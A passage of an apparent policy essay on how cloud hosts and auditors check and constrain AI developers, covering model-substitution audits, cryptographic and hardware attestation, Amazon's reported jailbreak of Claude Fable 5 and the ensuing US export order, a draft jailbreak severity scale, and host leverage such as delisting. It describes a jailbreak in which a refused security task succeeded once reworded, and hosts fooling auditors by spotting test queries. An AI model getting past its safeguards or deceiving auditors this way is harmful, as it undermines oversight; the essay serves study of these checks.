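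An auditor also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Anyone can download Qwen, but for Claude the auditor would have to use Anthropic's own service. A match between Bedrock and that service would show that they run the same model, but not that it is the model METR or AISI tested earlier.

A host could also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. If it substituted 10% of them, an auditor who sent 200 requests would get an average of 20 unmarked substitute answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that rival tests had no power to detect substitution at this level once they were adjusted to tolerate the same legitimate settings as its own method. That method measures how unlikely each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. A legitimate change in settings shifts the scores of all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand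 out. To calculate these scores, the auditor must be able to run the claimed model, which for Claude would probably require Anthropic's help.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of requests a service has sent to another model. But a dishonest host might recognise an auditor's unusual questions and answer only those with the correct model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warned. End users can check even less. A Lyft passenger, for example, sees only the finished assistant and can't control the settings or instructions that Lyft adds.

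Customers who can identify the model still can't confirm that the host's safeguards are running. They may notice that Fable's classifiers have stepped in when another model takes over, but they can't tell from an answer whether AWS later scanned the conversation or one of its employees read it.

### Cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published a stronger check on a model's identity, a research prototype called FlashProve that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. The operator first publishes a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights, called a commitment, and then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

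This could show whether an evaluator's findings apply to the model on a host's platform. For example, METR could record the fingerprint of the model it tested, and customers could later check whether Bedrock's answers came from the same weights. A regulator that required hosts to serve only approved models could use the same check.

The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. Generating the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) was almost 19 megabytes, and a customer needed about 17 seconds to check it. FlashProve is still much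 faster than an earlier system. By Anthropic's account, it processes about 110 tokens a second, whereas the earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

FlashProve also can't yet handle normal use. It works only with text of up to 1,024 tokens, far shorter than many real conversations, and with one type of model design. It proves the output of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while hosts normally use a faster form of arithmetic that rounds differently. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that in a test of 192 ordinary replies, none matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position. A host would therefore have to change how it runs the model or accept a looser check. Anthropic has not announced plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services.

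A host could check a random sample of its requests to reduce the work. But to prevent cheating, it would have to commit to each answer before learning which ones the auditor would choose.

Hardware attestation should take much less computation, because the host doesn't have to prove each calculation. As the server starts, a secure chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer installed. An outside checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of approved software. If the host has changed the software, the fingerprint won't match any on the list.

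The signature matters because a host could publish the correct fingerprint of a model and then run a different one. Anera Labs notes in its newsletter that a published fingerprint doesn't prove which weights answered a particular request. Attestation can prove this if the approved software loads only the approved weights and sends its answers through a connection that the secure chip protects.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes related tools as a way to improve the security of the company's model weights and users' data. On Bedrock, attestation could also let Anthropic confirm that AWS was running the current classifiers, without gaining access to customers' prompts. The measured software would have to include both the classifiers and their settings. Otherwise AWS could run the right classifier with a threshold so high that it blocked almost nothing.

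AWS would have to cooperate, since customers can't install secure chips in its data centres or make it publish the fingerprints. Customers would also have to trust the chip's maker. Amazon designs the Trainium chips that run much of Claude, so if it also made the security hardware, customers would be relying on Amazon to verify its own systems. Another manufacturer's chip would be a more independent check, although AWS would still have physical control of the server.

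## What happened when Amazon found a weakness in Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, Amazon researchers testing one of Anthropic's safety claims found a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US government about it. Just over a day later, nobody could use the model on any platform.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June alongside the less restricted Mythos 5, which can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack. The vetted customers for Mythos belonged to Project Glasswing, whose members use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. On release day AWS repeated Anthropic's assurance to its own customers, advertising "strong safeguards designed to make it safe for broader use".

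Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private firms and the company's own staff had already spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden cyber abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that it didn't expect any developer to prevent all narrower jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own model card and reports that AISI jailbroke Fable within hours, then needed only days to extend the method from single exchanges to longer, more independent tasks.

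### Amazon's finding and Jassy's call

Amazon was well placed to test Fable because it was one of the 12 launch partners in Glasswing, so its staff already knew what the less restricted model could do. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* reports that they gave security tasks to Fable, Mythos and an Opus model, using programs with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems, but it did much of the same work when the researchers reworded the task. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that Fable had identified a number of vulnerabilities this way and had once written code showing how to exploit one.

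The fullest account of what Amazon did next is *The week that changed AI*, a Fortune article by Herrera and Nolan (2026). They report that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic". On Thursday 11 June, Jassy mentioned the weakness to White House officials during a call scheduled some time earlier about another subject. The officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and also told him he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

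Other reports differ on how this began. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* opens with Amazon calling officials on Thursday night to share a report, and mentions no earlier notice to Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon's only public comment was that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it keeps those discussions private. This is consistent with a government request but doesn't confirm one.

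It is also unclear whether Anthropic knew of Amazon's findings before the Treasury did. Herrera and Nolan give no date for Amazon's notice. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a report it "believe[d]" was the basis of the government's action, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It therefore had Amazon's findings by then, but apparently had to infer that they were the reason for the order.

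Other companies also raised concerns. Axios reported that at least five others called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, though GeekWire's summary of that report counts Amazon among the five. CNAS says officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies. None of the three sources names the other companies, which may have had their own findings or been repeating Amazon's.

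### Ninety minutes to withdraw the model

Anthropic and the administration also disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told on a 1 p.m. Eastern call that it had 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details.

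Anthropic's Dario Amodei then spoke to officials several times, arguing that the weakness was narrow and that other models could do the same things. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the government asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and he refused. A senior official quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said instead that Amodei asked for more time and information but didn't commit to pulling the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Officials could reasonably have taken his response as a refusal, even if Amodei thought he was still negotiating.

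Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the 90 minutes would have run out. The company now needed a licence to make Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, because US export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country.

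Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. On Bedrock, AWS itself had to shut off Fable. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised businesses to confirm that no supplier was still sending their traffic to the suspended models through a managed service or a secondary platform. A company could be using Fable without choosing it if a sales or programming tool automatically switched to the newest Claude model.

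### The legal basis of the order

The letter was an "is informed" notice, in which the Commerce Department confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had not used its export powers against an AI model before.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the basis for the order was doubtful. Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, but applied it to foreigners from every country, including allies. It also had to show that Anthropic exported something when Fable answered a prompt. The user receives only text, not the weights or source code, and the department had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because rivals can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers (distillation).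 The essay finds that argument weak because a merely potential transfer doesn't count as a release under the same rules. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June.

A cloud host has its own interest in whether a model's answer counts as an export. If it does, AWS is exporting every time Bedrock serves a customer overseas.

Amazon's role in the order is also disputed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's model-testing centre. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order because this kind of notice doesn't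 require it.

Officials had other worries about Anthropic. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the government acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise, and officials had lost some trust in Anthropic when it approved about 50 more organisations to use Mythos. The Pentagon and Anthropic were also disputing the military use of Claude. Amazon's report seems to have prompted the order, but the government was already considering one.

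### How serious was the weakness?

Anthropic judged the jailbreak's severity by what it gave an attacker who could already use other models. It gave less capable models the same task Fable had performed in Amazon's report, and many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic then tried the one demonstration of an exploit on eight models, and all of them could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart and had involved only "routine defensive cybersecurity work".

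This is good evidence that Amazon's examples were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about the technique. Amazon's researchers had used known flaws and flaws they had planted, which suit an experiment because the answers can be checked. If a weaker model can also find an easy flaw, that doesn't show what Fable would have done with the same prompts and a much harder program. To find out, testers would have to apply the technique to flaws that only Mythos can find, and then count how many Fable reported. Anthropic's account doesn't describe such a test. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake in the result, although it did name the models it used.

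Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. She has helped write international standards for reporting software flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, the department she was criticising. She didn't think the technique was a bypass. She argued that the prompts had worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, and that the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing whether a repair worked. Anthropic later described code that demonstrated an exploit, which sounds more alarming but can be nearly the same thing as a test script, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack and see whether it fails.

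Moussouris also found the technique easy to use, according to Fortune (2026). That could count against Anthropic, since more people can repeat an easy method, but she thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Other specialists had not seen the paper when they signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. According to GeekWire, Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that Amazon's report showed Fable finding bugs in at least four programs, which was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

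Officials focused on what Mythos could do rather than on Amazon's examples. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. On this view, a hole in Fable's safeguards matters even if GPT-5.5 could find the same bugs, because the hole might give access to Mythos's abilities, which GPT-5.5 lacks. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and of dismissing the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the flaw or paused access.

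The officials' concern was reasonable, but they published nothing to show that the technique gave access to those abilities. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details either. On the public record, Amazon had shown that Fable's classifiers could miss a kind of request they were supposed to stop, but there was no evidence that this would let an attacker do anything new.

### The repair

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington for talks over the weekend. The talks had ended by Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible with present methods. By 18 June the two sides were working on a narrower deal that would restore access and set out how to judge future jailbreaks.

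The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's services and to Bedrock the next day, just under three weeks after the shutdown. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, whereas Anthropic wrote that the controls on both models had been lifted. However, Anthropic was still consulting the government about which other partners could use Mythos.

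Anthropic's main change was to train a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and in the rest Fable may give information too vague to help an attacker. AWS's red team worked with Anthropic on the new protections. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI meant the old safeguards too, its judgement is hard to reconcile with the decision to withdraw the model worldwide.

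The 99% figure applies to one technique, and an attacker who finds it blocked will look for another. Anthropic didn't publish how many prompts it tried or how much it varied them.

The repair is also limited because blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws and reproduced the same exploit in Anthropic's severity test. Anyone who repeated Amazon's experiment after 1 July might get much the same answers from Opus. If Anthropic was right about the severity, the new classifier did very little to hinder attackers. It matters much more if the officials were right, because it would stop people from using the technique to reach capabilities that Opus lacks.

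The change made the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not publish a rate. If the classifier wrongly stopped one more request in every 200, a software company that sent 100,000 a day would have 500 more diverted to a weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that users had already complained before the shutdown that Fable was too restrictive. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defence, and Anthropic's own account supports her on this point.

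Anthropic had chosen from the start to have its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request would have to look very innocent to get through. It made this safety margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak only gets through requests that fall within the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classified Amazon's finding as minor.

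After Fable's return, Anthropic published more detailed guidance, sorting cyber requests into four categories. The classifiers should block all requests for things like ransomware, and also block work such as writing exploits, which both professionals and attackers do. They block a large share of a third category, which includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. They should allow routine work, including repairs to simple or already identified flaws. Amazon's technique exploited how close the last two categories are, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

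### A scale for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had drawn opposite conclusions from the same finding and had no agreed way to settle the disagreement. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common framework for rating jailbreaks. It published a fuller version within days, as Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

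The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria. The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the technique could cause harm.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can already do the same | The output substantially speeds up even experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
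| Ease of weaponisation | The user needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works with one prompt, or on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | The technique is public, or so obvious that it might as well be |

The scores add up to a level on what Anthropic calls the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists. They may not lower it, which at least prevents a developer from arguing a bad score down.

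Capability gain matters most. If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however easy the technique is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month would have been severe, because Anthropic assumes in the example that no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

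If the two sides used the scale to rate Amazon's finding, they would have the same disagreement again. On Anthropic's evidence, there was no capability gain, so the rating would be CJS-0. An official who thought the technique gave access to part of Mythos would add points for capability gain and more for ease of use. The draft provides common terms and describes an experiment that would settle the disagreement, but it doesn't make any independent party responsible for running it.

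Four days before Anthropic's announcement, CNAS had proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them across companies' models and judge their severity. Three of CNAS's four criteria resemble Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also for long tasks that the model carries out with some independence, and Anthropic's list has no direct equivalent. The larger difference is who does the scoring. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell Claude and own part of Anthropic, so they share its interest in keeping scores low, even if their security teams want them accurate.

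Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft jailbreak scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. That system is useful largely because so many organisations apply it. Anthropic's page, however, still describes the jailbreak scale as an early draft and asks for comments, and the partners do not appear to have adopted a final version.

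With the draft, Anthropic promised to begin putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class, to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, and to let officials test its new safeguards. It also set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock and opened a programme through which outside researchers can submit suspected jailbreaks of Fable. The draft places no matching duties on a host and sets no level at which AWS should stop offering a model.

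### Was Amazon right to tell the government?

Amazon's researchers found the weakness within two days of Fable's release, which shows that a host can find faults in a developer's safeguards. The episode shows much less about enforcement, because there is no public sign that AWS restricted Fable on Bedrock before the government acted. AWS could have stopped offering the model on Bedrock, but only the government could restrict it on every platform at once.

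People have interpreted Amazon's decision to go to the government in very different ways. The most favourable reading is that it was responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. If Herrera and Nolan's sources are right, Amazon told Anthropic promptly. It didn't publish the technique, and its red team later helped with the repair. But Jassy spoke to Bessent within two days of the release, when Anthropic had no fix ready. Amazon would have had good reason to warn the authorities early if it believed attacks were imminent. Whether it believed that is unknown, and Jassy's remark about every company's models suggests a more general worry.

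The choice of official also mattered, because Bessent could act on the information but had no laboratory to check it. If the report had gone to CAISI first, it might have led to an experiment before an ultimatum. According to Herrera and Nolan, White House officials sent Jassy to Bessent, so the government shares responsibility for that choice.

AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, a commentator's newsletter, argues that Amazon has a conflict of interest. Amazon has ties to Anthropic, but it also sells competing models on Bedrock, none of which the order affected. The newsletter argues that Amazon can hardly judge Claude neutrally when it has its own Nova models and a stake in OpenAI.

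Those facts show that Amazon had a conflict of interest, but not that it acted on it. The order also hurt Amazon as a seller of Claude and a shareholder in Anthropic. Jassy didn't single out Anthropic when he spoke to Bessent, and other companies were calling officials at the same time. Some of Amazon's engineers seem to have been surprised. One told Herrera and Nolan that staff were joking that the company had "snitched". Amazon then stepped back from the negotiations, which is consistent with both embarrassment and good faith.

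Others have called the affair an overreaction. The evidence for that is stronger, but it applies mostly to the government. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" because it barred even Canadian and British staff at Anthropic from their research (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*). Amazon reported a weakness that Anthropic agrees was real. Amazon didn't write the letter, and it is unclear whether Jassy expected anything like it, but he must have known that relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad.

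On the available evidence, Amazon seems to have been right to test Fable and report what it found. Whether it was right to go to the top of the government so quickly depends on facts it has kept private. It could answer much of the criticism by publishing when it told Anthropic, what Anthropic replied, and whether officials had asked for the test.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, according to Nolan. Hosts may also become more reluctant to report weaknesses, because a security team at AWS now knows that a finding about one model can remove it from sale worldwide and cut off the revenue from it. A developer may want tighter limits on what a host can test and whom it can tell. Neither company has shown signs of ending the relationship so far, and AWS offered Fable 5.1 on 1 September,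 the day Anthropic released it.

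## What can a host do to a developer that falls short?

Amazon reported the weakness in Fable 5 to Anthropic and the US government. A host that is unhappy with a developer's response can also add its own filters, withhold computing power, use any rights it has as an investor, or delay, limit or remove the model's listing.

The table lists these options from mildest to most severe, with the basis for each in AWS's published terms where there is one. Private contracts may extend or remove any of these rights.

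| Option | Known basis | Speed | Who else it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice | None needed, unless a confidentiality clause limits what the host may share | Hours | Possible victims, if attackers use the weakness while the companies talk |
| Extra filters | The host's control of the servers and its rules for customers | Hours for a new instruction to the model; longer for a new classifier | Customers whose harmless requests the filters block |
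| Delayed or restricted listing | The host's own choice, unless a private contract sets a date | Immediate | Customers who have to wait |
| Delisting | AWS's right to remove marketplace products that may break its policies or the law | Hours | Businesses whose products call the model |
| Withholding computing power | Suspension clauses in the Customer Agreement, unless a private contract replaces them | Hours or days for existing servers; months for future capacity | Everyone who uses the developer's models on those servers |
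| Investor rights | Share agreements, mostly unpublished | Usually weeks or months | Other shareholders and the developer's staff |

### Private notice

A private notice takes little effort and doesn't alert attackers. But the developer decides how to respond, so a notice works best when the sender can credibly threaten something worse. Apple's dealings with xAI, which makes the Grok models, are a good example, although Apple acted as an app store owner, not a cloud host.

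In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok on the social network X to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) puts the total at about 3 million images in 12 days, 23,000 of them probably showing minors. The OECD labels this summary AI-generated, so its figures may be unreliable. Three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office.

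Apple left both apps up but demanded a content moderation plan from the teams behind them. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes what followed, based on a letter from Apple to the senators that NBC News obtained. Apple rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then accepted a revised version of X but rejected Grok again, warning that it could remove the app. Apple approved a later version of Grok, though NBC News reported that users could still get past some of the new restrictions by rewording prompts.

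Apple's threat was credible because Apple reviews every version of an app before distributing it. A cloud host can similarly review each new model a developer delivers before selling it. The host has less control over a model already on sale, because rejecting an update would leave the faulty version running. It would have to threaten to remove the model.

### Extra filters and a delayed listing for Grok 4

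Microsoft has gone further than a private notice with Grok. Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft strikes deal with Musk to host Grok AI* (2025) reported that Microsoft agreed to host xAI's models in May 2025, days after the Grok chatbot had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, told Microsoft's audience that there would always be some mistakes.

xAI released its next major model, Grok 4, on 9 July, shortly after Grok had praised Hitler on X. The company published no system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a leading model, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

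Microsoft puts most new OpenAI models on its Azure cloud the day they come out, but held back Grok 4. Its red team attacked the model throughout July, and a source described some early reports as "very ugly", according to The Verge's *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (2025). Microsoft then prepared a private preview for a handful of customers. The Verge relied on unnamed sources, but *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* (Tom's Hardware) also describes a private preview before the general release.

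Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all its customers on 29 September, nearly 12 weeks after xAI's own release. Microsoft said it had worked closely with xAI over the previous month and put the model through safety tests and compliance checks. It turned on its own filter, Azure AI Content Safety, by default and included it in the price. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, appeared during the delay. Microsoft may have pressed xAI to publish it, but neither company has said so.

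Even after the extra time, Microsoft's evaluations found Grok 4 "less aligned" than other models it sold directly, according to its catalogue page, *Grok 4* (2025). Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft sold it anyway, but warned customers to run their own evaluations first.

Microsoft added a stronger measure for Grok 4.1, a safety prompt that customers can't switch off. Microsoft's *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* also describes this prompt, but the passage refers to Grok 4.1, so it is unclear whether the newer model has it. A host can insert such a prompt into every request and change it within hours, without retraining the model or asking the developer for help. But the model processes the prompt as more text, so a jailbreak that overcomes the developer's training may also overcome the prompt. A separate filter is harder to bypass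 this way because it checks the output independently.

For Grok 4.3, Microsoft requires customers to use both safety prompts and its content filter. Microsoft found this model "less safe" than the others it sells directly, with a much higher success rate for jailbreaks, and warned that the required safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks" (Microsoft's *grok-4.3*). It doesn't explain on that page how it checks that customers comply, and customers who want harmful output have a strong reason not to.

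Microsoft's handling of Grok is the clearest public case of a host testing another company's model, publishing an unfavourable result and acting on it. Microsoft also repeatedly found Grok models worse than their rivals but kept adding new ones.

Other hosts may not have reached the same view. AWS added Grok 4.3 to Bedrock on 15 June 2026 and recommended it for customer support, web development and case law research (*Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). If xAI had found Microsoft's conditions too strict, it could have sent customers to AWS.

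### A joint board that the host could bypass

Microsoft and OpenAI tried to make release decisions together through a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes date from 2021, according to Microsoft. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later used in a product. They used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

The best-known failure of this arrangement was reportedly Microsoft's. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam Online's summary of the investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

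Whether the Indian tests used OpenAI's models has been disputed. A Microsoft spokesman told The New York Times in 2024 that they had not. Fortune (2023) had reported that users in India apparently encountered the Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, months before its strange behaviour made headlines. That supports the claim that Microsoft ran an early test, but it doesn't establish which model answered the users.

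OpenAI also warned Microsoft to add its technology to Bing slowly, according to The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. The article reports that a few Microsoft teams had access to OpenAI's code and model weights. A host with that access can start a test on its own servers even if a joint board has decided against it. The developer could prevent this only with a technical lock, such as server software that won't load a new model until both companies have signed the release.

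### Delisting

A host can delist a model quickly. AWS took Fable 5 off Bedrock within hours of the government's order in June 2026. But no major host is publicly known to have removed a leading developer's model on its own initiative because of a safety failure.

The Grok deepfakes gave hosts an obvious occasion to act. The Atlantic asked companies that supplied xAI with infrastructure for comment, but Google, Oracle, Nvidia, Apple and AMD "kept quiet", according to The Verge's *The latest on Grok’s gross AI deepfakes problem*. Apple was pressing xAI in private at the time, so the others may also have acted without saying so. Still, no cloud host is known to have withdrawn Grok.

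The problem still existed when AWS added Grok to Bedrock. Three days earlier, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described WIRED tests in which Grok accepted prompts that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused. AWS (2026) later offered Grok 4.6 to US government customers that August.

The hosts have a partial defence. People made the images with X and Grok's own apps, which xAI controls, and the Grok 4.3 model that Microsoft sells produces only text. Delisting it would not have stopped the images, but it would have put commercial pressure on xAI over a different product. The cost to a host would probably have been small, because one estimate in Fortune (2026) puts all of Grok's revenue at less than $1 billion a year. Fear of losing sales therefore doesn't fully explain why the hosts kept it.

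Delisting a popular model does much more damage to customers. A company that has built an assistant on Claude would have to switch it to another model, rewrite its prompts and test everything again. The host can limit the disruption by closing the model to new customers first, or by going back to an earlier version without the fault.

### Withholding computing power

A host can in principle turn off a developer's models if the developer trains and runs them on servers rented from the host. The best precedents involve ordinary customers, not AI developers.

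In January 2021, AWS stopped hosting Parler, a social network with about 15 million accounts that was popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Parler moderated posts mainly in response to complaints. AWS had told the company several times that users' posts broke its acceptable use policy, according to *Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a 2021 post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, AWS gave Parler notice on the 9th and cut it off late the next day.

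Parler sued for breach of contract, antitrust violations and interference with its business. It didn't deny that users had posted forbidden content, but said it was working on the problem. On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington wrote in its summary in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021) that Parler had "fallen far short" of raising serious questions about the merits of its claims.

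The ruling helps hosts, but it was preliminary. Rothstein stated that she was not dismissing Parler's underlying claims, so she didn't finally decide whether AWS had been entitled to act. Parler's customer agreement was of the kind that gives AWS broad rights to suspend, but Anthropic and OpenAI have negotiated contracts worth many billions of dollars, which may require longer notice or limit the grounds for suspension. AWS also had better evidence against Parler than it would usually have against a developer, because anyone with a Parler account could read the posts.

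Microsoft has investigated a customer whose activity it could not read. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft had already conducted a review that found no evidence that its technology was being used to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it opened a second review with an outside law firm.

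On 25 September, seven weeks after the report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. The records supported parts of the newspaper's account, including the use of storage in the Netherlands.

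A host could investigate a developer the same way, using records of which servers it rents and where its data goes. But Microsoft acted only after journalists told it what to look for. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to take it to AWS. Microsoft enforced its terms but may not have stopped the surveillance.

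Neither case closely matches Anthropic's. If AWS turned off Anthropic's servers, it would interrupt hospitals, banks and programmers who had done nothing wrong. It could also stop safety research and the classifiers that run on the same machines. AWS could take the more practical step of postponing new capacity, which would leave Anthropic with less computing power for its next model without interrupting service to current users. AWS would need a contract that allowed this, since Anthropic has already bought future capacity.

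### Investor rights

Amazon's recent stock in Anthropic carries no votes, but an investor can still hold back money it hasn't yet paid. Amazon could have attached safety milestones, as well as commercial ones, to the later part of its investment. Those safety milestones would create pressure only when a payment was approaching.

An investor can also use influence that no contract gives it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff, so the directors risked losing most of the company's staff to Microsoft. Altman was back in charge within five days. Here a host used its influence to protect a developer's management from the board that was supposed to oversee it.

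### What would delisting cost the host?

The hosts have rarely used their stronger options, and money is a likely reason. The following example and its figures are hypothetical.

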